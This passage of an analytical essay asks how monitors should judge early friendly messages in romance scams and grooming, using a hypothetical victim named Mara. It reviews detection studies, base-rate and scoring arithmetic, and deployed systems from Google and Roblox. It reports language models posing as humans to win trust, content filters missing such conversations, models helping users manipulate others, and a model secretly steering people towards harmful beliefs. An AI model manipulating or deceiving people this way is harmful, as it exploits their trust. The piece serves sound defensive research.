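Romance fraud is closer to Mara's situation, since the targets are adults and the aim is usually money. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) point out that these scams can involve weeks or months of trust-building conversation, which makes them very hard to investigate on a large scale. To get around this, they built a program that plays the victim and keeps the scammer talking.

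Real victims seem to recognise fraud only gradually. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in interviews with 24 people in Iran who had fallen for romance scams. Earlier research reviewed in the paper suggests this is because fraud may at first look just like honest contact, and people can easily explain away a single odd detail, though several together are harder to dismiss. The Iranian victims also had few people to consult, because the law there prohibits romantic relationships before marriage. But these victims, too, gave their accounts after learning they had been deceived.

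*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) followed trust as it developed. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, a person and a language model posing as one. Both partners tried to build a friendship, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. The difference is only about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the comparison is rough. Still, the study shows that a week of friendly messages from a model can be enough to get a small request granted.

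The volunteers don't seem to have seen the request coming. Some briefly doubted whether the model was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was. Gressel and colleagues report no suspicion that the friendliness was leading up to something. However, they don't appear to have asked about this, and volunteers in a university study have less reason to be wary than someone a stranger contacts online.

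Afterwards the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues think hindsight bias is the most plausible explanation. I doubt it is the whole explanation, because guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the messages probably contained real clues. But the reveal had also made the question easier. The volunteers now only had to say which of two partners seemed more like a machine, whereas during the week they would have had to wonder, unprompted, whether a pleasant new friend was one. Mara is in a similar position after message twelve. She can now search the old messages for signs of a scheme, and may find real ones that nobody could have expected her to notice at the time.

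The experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also used a model instructed to build rapport. But the model was promoting a particular answer in the same conversation, which lasted at most five minutes, so there were no early moves to study separately.

### What filters and detectors look for

Gressel and colleagues also generated 250 week-long conversations that covered only the friendly stages of a scam, and ran three companies' content filters on every message. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, had flagged 97.6% of a set of tax scams, but only 2% of these conversations. Google's flagged 1.6% and OpenAI's 18.8%. The researchers checked the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. One filter, for example, had classed affectionate teasing as harassment.

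This doesn't show that the conversations were indistinguishable from honest ones, since nobody had designed the filters to tell the two apart. OpenAI's filter flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, so it was reacting to something in the scam conversations, though perhaps only their flirtatious tone or their length.

The request may never reach a filter. In the criminal operations that Gressel and colleagues investigated, low-level workers befriend the victims, then pass them to senior staff who try to take their money. Many of the workers are trafficking victims themselves. This resembles the handover case, except that the workers have reason to know what their friendliness is for.

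Designers of systems that detect such schemes may decide in advance how to treat early moves. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, trained a program to interrupt grooming conversations as early as possible. To reduce false alarms, they labelled the opening stage, in which the abuser builds trust by imitating ordinary conversation, as not risky, and penalised the program during training for interrupting there. They note that earlier warnings are generally wrong more often.

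*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its detector uses GPT-4o to match each message to the closest of seven stages of a romance scam, including a grooming stage before the demand for money. None of the stages is for honest conversation, and "friendly" is one of the scam-related labels the model has to look for. An and colleagues' program should let Mara's first eleven messages pass, while this one would probably class many of them as grooming. Each program would give the same result in all five versions of her story, so neither result would tell us anything about the correspondent.

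### What do people call manipulative?

The grooming studies asked people whether John was an abuser, not whether his kindness was manipulative. No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge the same friendly message while varying only the speaker's intention or only the outcome. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) asked 1,137 Americans how manipulative a chatbot's reply seemed. But it varied the tactic the chatbot used when a user said goodbye, such as pressing the user to respond, so it measured reactions to different words.

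The closest evidence about outcomes comes from research on sexual consent. *Momentary versus Retrospective Sexual Consent Perceptions* describes an earlier study by Jozkowski, in which 20 people read about a sexual encounter in stages. They first took certain cues as possible signs of consent. After learning that one character had refused, they used the same cues as evidence that the encounter was nonconsensual. Learning of the refusal changed how they read the earlier cues, much as message twelve changes how Mara reads message five. In a larger experiment about a consensual encounter, however, people showed hindsight bias about making out but not about other sexual behaviour.

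It would be fairly easy to test this directly with Mara's story. Everyone would read the same eleven messages, then learn whether the correspondent had planned a request and whether one ever came. The four combinations are the planned, opportunist and abandoned cases, plus a sincere friend who never asks for anything. People who judge by intention should find message five about equally manipulative in the planned and abandoned cases, while people who judge by outcome should treat the planned and opportunist cases alike. It would also be worth telling another group only that the request came, to see whether they assume it was planned.

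### Mara rereads message five

Hindsight bias plausibly contributes to the feeling that an early move was manipulative all along, but without such an experiment this is only a guess. The existing studies measure how well people think they would have predicted an outcome, not how manipulative they think an act was, though the two are easy to confuse.

After message twelve, when Mara rereads the sentence about the two cups, she may see it as a technique. She may conclude that the correspondent was already after her savings, which is possible. She may also conclude that the message revealed the scheme and that she should have noticed. The grooming experiments suggest that people reach the second conclusion far too easily. Winters and Jeglic worry that this tendency leads the public to blame families for missing signs that hardly anyone would have recognised, and Mara may blame herself in the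 same way.

Her feeling would be correct in the planned case. But she would probably feel just as certain in the opportunist case, so she can't tell from the strength of the feeling which correspondent she had.

Mara could show the first eleven messages to someone who doesn't know about the twelfth. If that person sees only condolences, Mara probably sees a sign of a scheme in message five because she knows what happened next. This wouldn't clear the correspondent, since a careful schemer's early messages would look harmless too, but it might persuade her that she hadn't been a fool.

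## What should a monitor do before any harm has occurred?

A monitor that reads Mara's messages as they arrive has to decide at message five whether to warn her, before message twelve arrives. Most automatic monitors are trained on past conversations, so what they flag depends on how people labelled them.

The simplest method is to label a whole conversation and give every message in it the same label. The same message five then counts as manipulative only if the conversation ended in exploitation. Suppose the sentence about the kitchen occurs in 1,000 exploitative conversations and 99,000 innocent ones. Given only that sentence, the best possible detector can only estimate a 1% chance of exploitation. A larger model wouldn't do better, because nothing in the sentence separates the two groups.

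This problem often doesn't show up in test sets. Exploitative conversations are rare, so researchers tend to collect as many as they can and add a similar number of innocent ones. In this example, they would keep the 1,000 exploitative conversations and drop 98,000 of the innocent ones. The sentence about the kitchen would then come from an exploitative conversation half the time, so a detector that flagged it would look fifty times as reliable as it is.

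An and colleagues compared two ways of labeling the conversations used to train a grooming detector. They tested each on 69 grooming conversations and 11,733 normal ones. When they gave every turn the label of its whole conversation, the detector caught all 69, but only 1% of its alarms were right, so it flagged more than half of the normal conversations. When they labeled each turn individually and marked ordinary trust-building as not risky, the same kind of detector still caught all 69, and 63% of its alarms were right.

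They also showed that the share of correct alarms depends on how common grooming is in the test data. On a stricter count, which treats an alarm at a harmless turn as a mistake even in a grooming conversation, 47.5% of their final program's alarms were right. When they cut the normal conversations to ten for each grooming one, the same program's figure rose to 81.9%. Their results imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of normal conversations. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were grooming, about one alarm in six would be right. Even that may be optimistic, because the normal conversations averaged only 36 turns, compared with about 2,050 for the grooming ones, and a long, sincere friendship would give the program many more chances to make a mistake.

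Newer datasets treat early turns in different ways. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a detector that monitors conversations in which customers tell a company's service staff what has happened to them. It learns to withhold judgement while the exchange is harmless and to name a type of scam once there is evidence for it. Yue and colleagues avoid judging early turns separately by scoring whole dialogues.

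### What a kind message is worth as evidence

A monitor can use weak evidence without calling anything manipulative. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations with new online acquaintances leads to exploitation. This *base rate* is the risk before the monitor has read anything. Suppose warm personal sympathy occurs in 80% of the exploitative conversations and 40% of the innocent ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would occur in 80 exploitative and 39,960 innocent ones. A conversation with such sympathy therefore has a 0.2% chance of being exploitative, which is twice the base rate but still tiny. In a test set where half the conversations were exploitative, the figure would be 67%.

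The calculation is easier with odds. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, and a cue that is twice as common in exploitative conversations doubles them. Suppose the correspondent tries to separate Mara from her sister, and this cue is 14 times as common in exploitative conversations, roughly the ratio in the survey of adults abused as children. By itself, it raises the odds to 14 to 999, a risk of 1.4%. Both cues together raise them to 28 to 999, or about 2.7%.

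Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the cues are independent within each group, meaning that conversations with one cue are no more likely than others to have the other. If the monitor doubled the odds for each of Mara's eleven kind messages, the odds would reach 2,048 to 999, a risk of 67%, based only on condolences. But someone who was kind in message three will probably be kind in message four for the same reason, so the second kindness adds little new evidence.

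Whether a monitor should act on a given risk depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the risk is p, staying silent does, on average, p times the harm of a miss, and acting does (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. Acting is better when the odds, p/(1 − p), exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss does 200 times as much harm as a needless warning, the monitor should warn when the odds are above 1 to 200, a risk of about 0.5%. Blocking a sincere friend does much more harm than a needless warning. If a miss does only 4 times as much harm as a needless block, the monitor should block when the risk is above 20%.

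These ratios are invented. The table below adds another invented assumption, that a hurried request to move savings is 100 times as common in exploitative conversations as in innocent ones.

| What the monitor has seen | Risk | Warn? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% | No | No |
| Rapport | 0.2% | No | No |
| Isolation | 1.4% | Yes | No |
| Rapport and isolation | 2.7% | Yes | No |
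| Rapport and the request | 16.7% | Yes | No |
| Rapport, isolation and the request | 73.7% | Yes | Yes |

Mara's conversation contains no isolation, so its risk stays at about 0.2% for eleven messages and jumps to 16.7% at the twelfth. On these numbers, the monitor should stay silent until the twelfth message, then warn her without blocking it.

A caution given at a probability of 1.4% would be wrong about 71 times out of 72. It may still be worth giving, but only if its wording does little harm when it is wrong. People who get many false warnings may also stop reading them, so each false warning does more harm than it first appears to.

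The case for early warnings also depends heavily on how well late ones work. The calculation so far counts silence at message five as a miss, although the monitor will get another chance. Suppose a warning at message twelve would prevent 90% of the harm that a warning at message five would prevent. Waiting would then do only a tenth as much harm as a miss, and the threshold for an early warning would rise from 0.5% to 4.8%, which even the two cues together don't reach. If a late warning worked only half as well as an early one, the threshold would be 1%, and the isolation cue alone would be enough to justify an early warning.

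### Scoring a detector for speed

Researchers who want early detection have to decide how much to reward it. David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed a well-known measure, *early risk detection error* (ERDE), in 2016, and researchers have used it to test programs that look for signs of depression in people's posts. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the formula, in which lower scores are better. A miss scores 1 and a false alarm scores a fixed amount. A correct alarm after k messages scores 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)), where o is a deadline researchers choose.

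With a deadline of 5, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.12 at message three, 0.5 at message five and 0.999 at message twelve. A detector that waited for the request that exploits Mara would score almost the same as one that never reacted. With a deadline of 50, the alarm at message twelve would receive almost no penalty. The deadline therefore determines in advance whether message twelve is too late, but that should depend on whether Mara still has her savings.

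The penalty for a false alarm matters just as much. In the first ERDE competition, 52 of the 401 people in the test were depressed, and the penalty for a false alarm was about 0.13, or an eighth of the penalty for a miss. Under that scoring, a program that flagged everybody after one post would average 0.115 with the deadline of 5, slightly better than the 0.130 for flagging nobody. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) describes a different weakness, which is that a program could pick out 18 depressed users who wrote little, miss the other 34, and get 0.085 with the deadline of 50. Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs to know how many cases each one misses as well as its ERDE score.

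ERDE also penalizes all false alarms equally. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests that a false alarm based on very little evidence may be more serious than a later one about someone whose behaviour is already ambiguous. This seems right for Mara's correspondent too. A warning after one message of sympathy would be harder to justify than a warning after a remark about her savings, even if both turned out to be wrong.

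A detector can also get credit for speed by guessing. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) set out the task of detecting grooming during a conversation. When An and colleagues tested a program built by this method, 29% of its alarms in grooming conversations came while people were exchanging personal information, and nearly half came at turns unrelated to grooming. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms, the program scored 0.355 when any alarm in a grooming conversation counted as correct, but 0.089 when the alarm had to come at a risky turn.

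Instead of building faster detectors, designers can change the setting so that people's aims show sooner. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) measure how far someone can get before an observer can be sure of their goal. In their airport example, passengers enter a hall by one door and leave through either the domestic or the international gates. Someone taking a shortest route can walk four steps before having to turn left or right and reveal their goal. One barrier in front of the door makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces the four steps to zero without lengthening anyone's shortest route. If passengers may wander up to two steps out of their way, they can take six steps before their goal is clear, and reducing this to zero takes three barriers.

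In Mara's case the figure is at least eleven messages. A platform could lower it by requiring anyone who earns money from selling investments to say so on their profile, or by allowing sales only in a separate channel. Like the barrier, this would place no burden on a sincere friend. The method has limits here because Keren and colleagues assume that people don't change their behavior when observed, while the planned correspondent is hiding something and the opportunist has no goal to reveal for the first eleven messages. But a duty to disclose would still apply to an opportunist who sells the fund for a living, because it depends on the person's job rather than their intention.

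### Monitors already in use

Google has built scam detection into Android phones. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that many scams begin innocently and become dangerous partway through, so filters that check only the first contact often miss them. A model on the phone looks for suspicious patterns as the conversation develops. For text messages, the feature is on by default, and the user can dismiss a warning or report and block the sender. For calls, it is off by default and beeps to tell both people it is running. In Google's example, the warning comes when a caller asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery.

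Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a later update, reports that the message feature has reached more than 20 countries. On some newer phones, a more capable model also looks for romance-baiting scams, in which someone builds a long relationship before proposing a fraudulent investment. Google acknowledges that these scams lack the typical warning signs.

The company's evidence that all this works is thin. It cites its own research and a survey of test users, which found that the call alerts made people more cautious. It also says that Android's protections together block or warn about more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many were actually malicious. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* cautions that the call feature is not 100% accurate.

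None of these pages gives a rate of false alarms, but *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a similar system wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations. It also flagged five (6.6%) of 76 innocent conversations that the researchers wrote to resemble the opening of a scam, such as a stranger who texts a wrong number and keeps chatting, or a relative who needs money. The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound, though with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as 14.5%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were a scam and the detector caught every one, a 2.7% rate would still produce about 27 false alarms for each real scam.

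Another of Google's measures responds to a risky action without assessing what the caller said earlier or why. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when people open a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with a number they haven't saved. The phone offers to end the call and stop sharing, and makes them wait 30 seconds before they can continue. The pause is meant to break the caller's influence and the sense of urgency.

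Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, uses a program called Sentinel to look for early signs of grooming in text chat (Roblox, 2025). The program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the list with two collections of chat messages. One contains chat from users with long, clean records, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. For example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the first collection and "Where are you from?" matches the second.

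One such question isn't enough to flag anyone, since children ask each other where they are from all the time. Sentinel measures how far rare high values skew a user's scores over time, because a few risky messages among hundreds of harmless ones would barely change the average. It also corrects for how much people write, so that users don't look dangerous merely because they send more messages. When the pattern is worrying enough, trained analysts investigate and decide what to do.

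At Roblox's scale, even tiny error rates matter. Users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, so a program that wrongly flagged one message in a million would give analysts about 6,100 false alarms to check daily. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped the company make about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such cases, or roughly one report for every 900 million messages. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this approach, and says it caught many of them before anyone could have filed a complaint.

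The company doesn't say how many innocent users the analysts investigated or how many of the 1,200 reports proved correct. The number of reports is also a doubtful measure of success. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox (2026) acknowledged that the center had identified possible improvements for the eight companies that send it the most reports, including Roblox, but defended the information it provides.

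Still, Sentinel's design suits early moves better than labeling each message would. When a child receives "Where are you from?", the question only contributes to a decision about whether a person should look more closely, so nobody has to decide at that point whether it was grooming.

### Gates and running commentaries

A chatbot can also help one person manipulate another, for instance by drafting the correspondent's messages to Mara. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) notes that such help can consist of steps, such as remembering someone's weaknesses or scheduling the next message, that look ordinary until a later stage. A filter that refuses all discussion of manipulation would also turn away victims who want advice.

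Tan, Igarashi and Echizen's follow-up study, *HRGuard* (2026), tests a gate that keeps a running total of risk. After each turn, it multiplies the previous total by 0.85 and adds the new turn's score. Help with isolating someone adds 3 points, for example, while protective advice subtracts 1. The gate stops the conversation if one turn scores 5, if the total reaches 6, or if a turn contains something severe such as financial grooming. Three turns that score 3 each give totals of 3, 5.55 and 7.7, so the third would trigger the gate even though no single turn would do so alone.

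One test of this approach used 1,000 five-turn conversations. In half, the user wanted to manipulate someone, and in the other half, the user feared being manipulated. Without a gate, eight models gave harmful help to the first group in 79% of conversations on average. When the gate checked both the user's requests and the model's replies, the judging model found no harmful help. The gate that checked only replies failed completely on one model, and the rates varied considerably with the choice of judge.

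This is weaker evidence about early moves than it may seem, because the gate usually stepped in at the second turn, when most of the manipulative users had already asked for something incriminating. The running total made little difference, since a version that looked only at individual turns stepped in about as often. The researchers also labeled the potential victims for the gate, which let them through. Without the labels, it wrongly blocked 5.2% of them with one model and 7.6% with another. If a service had 1,000 potential victims asking for help for every manipulator, it would turn away at least 52 of them for each manipulator it stopped.

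The monitor in Guo, Xu and Ritter's *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) can let the conversation continue, ask about the user's purpose, adjust the model's answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. Half of its training reward depends on how harmful the conversation turns out to be, and the other half depends on when it intervenes. When the user's goal is harmless, the monitor gets full marks for never intervening and at most 0.3 if it intervenes even once. When the goal is harmful, it gets nothing for never intervening and full marks for intervening once or twice.

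In a five-turn conversation, a single intervention increases the expected reward only if the chance of a harmful goal is above a threshold of 28% to 43%, depending on how much harm the intervention prevents. That threshold is reasonable for a refusal but very strict for a polite question, yet the reward penalizes both equally. The test set was also nearly balanced, with 132 harmful and 146 harmless goals, so a low rate of needless refusals there doesn't imply that most interventions would be justified in ordinary use.

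Other researchers leave the decision to the person in the conversation. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) criticises warnings based on a single moment because they don't help people understand how the risk has developed. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a running commentary on a chatbot's tactics. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a model that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring risky investments. About half saw an ordinary chat. The others got a notice after the model's third reply, followed by tags on any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click to see the relevant words, the tactic and the hidden aim.

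On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those who saw the commentary moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. This is the best evidence so far that a warning can work while someone is being manipulated. The commentary also made people trust the model's intentions less, though it had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the advice. Smith and colleagues worry that such a display might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system.

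The tags were accurate because they came from the model itself, which chose its tactic and aim before writing each reply. A monitor reading Mara's messages can't see her correspondent's plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, at 0.01 to 0.11. Since every participant talked to a manipulative model, the study also couldn't test how false tags affect an honest conversation. If tags can increase distrust, false ones could presumably lead Mara to distrust a friend.

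### What each answer would flag

A monitor guided by the intention-based answer should flag every message in the planned and abandoned cases. It can't identify them from the messages alone, so it would need other evidence, such as the correspondent's commission agreement. A company that runs a chatbot has more evidence available, since it can read the operator's instructions and test what purpose the model's comforting messages serve.

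Under the effect-based answer, a monitor watches Mara. It might notice that she no longer mentions her sister, or that she asks the correspondent's opinion about everything. She is equally exposed in the planned and opportunist cases, so it makes sense for a monitor to treat them alike. But a sincere friend could produce the same signs, so a good response would be to help her find somebody else to discuss money with rather than accuse the correspondent.

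Under the plan-based answer, the monitor would look for a familiar sequence, such as sympathy, then questions about savings, then an investment. At message five it would have seen only the sympathy, which is also how many friendships begin. In the handover case, it would have to follow Mara's conversations with both people to find any sequence, and it would be mistaken if it then counted the friend's comfort as part of a scheme.

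### Acting at the request

A more promising proposal is for the monitor to estimate risk throughout the conversation, label messages manipulative only when there is evidence for it, and intervene mainly when the request is made. It would record message five as part of a conversation with a 0.2% risk. That record would be accurate in the planned, opportunist and abandoned cases, because it describes the evidence available to the monitor and makes no claim about the sender. If investigators later found the correspondent's notes, they could label the early messages manipulative without claiming that the monitor should have identified them as such at the time.

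The evidence also improves most when the request arrives. At message twelve there is a specific fund, a deadline and a seller whose commission someone can check. A monitor can recommend a pause or a second opinion without deciding whether the correspondent planned this from the start. In the opportunist case, an alarm before message twelve could only have been right by luck, because there was no scheme to detect.

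Waiting is much harder to defend when children are involved. An adult may ask a child to continue the conversation somewhere the monitor can't follow, and what happens next may be far worse than losing money. If missing a case is 10,000 times as bad as having an analyst review a conversation, the analyst should review it whenever the risk is above 0.01%. Roblox therefore has good reason to collect weak signals early, as long as the first consequence is a careful review and not a ban. Asking to meet or to move to another app should also count as a request, even though it doesn't mention anything sexual.

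A speaker can cause harm without requesting anything. For example, a chatbot that makes someone dependent on it may harm them over months without selling anything. A monitor that checked only for requests would miss this, so it also has to check for effects such as isolation, whatever the speaker wants.

By message twelve, Mara may also not believe a warning, because she has trusted the correspondent for weeks and the warning comes from a program she has never thought about. Smith and colleagues' participants saw their first warning after three replies and sent at most ten messages in the whole conversation, so the experiment can't show how well a warning works against a long friendship.

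One remedy is for a platform to tell all new users that people they know only online may eventually ask for money, and that it is wise to talk to someone else before sending any. If a miss is 2,000 times as bad as showing this advice needlessly, the threshold for showing it is 0.05%. The base rate is twice that, so everybody should see it. Because the advice doesn't depend on anything the correspondent has written, it casts no suspicion on a particular kind message. Mara might also remember it at message twelve, whereas without it, a warning at that point would be the first she had heard of the danger.

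Acting when someone asks for money can also protect privacy. Google's software checks messages on the phone and skips conversations with saved contacts. Most people would want that exemption, but Mara might well have saved the number of someone who had comforted her for weeks. A pause before a large transfer would still apply to her, and nobody would have to read the condolences she received. If she agreed, a program on her phone could then check the earlier messages to see whether the person asking had tried to separate her from her family.

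Training a monitor raises a separate privacy problem, because the examples come from people's private conversations. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) explores a way to train the monitor on separate devices, without gathering all the messages in one place. This protects the people whose messages are used for training, but the finished monitor still reads other people's messages.

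Even a monitor that kept every message secret could do harm by treating kindness as a warning sign. On the figures above, if it cautioned everyone who received warm sympathy, it would give about 500 false warnings for each correct one. Many would go to bereaved people with few friends. Some of these people would withdraw from someone who cared about them. Their friends might also learn to write more coldly, and a count of prevented frauds would include neither loss.

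At message twelve, the monitor might suggest that Mara ask whether the correspondent earns anything if she invests, and that she wait a day and show the fund's charges to her sister. A sincere friend with nothing to gain could easily answer the question honestly and accept the delay.
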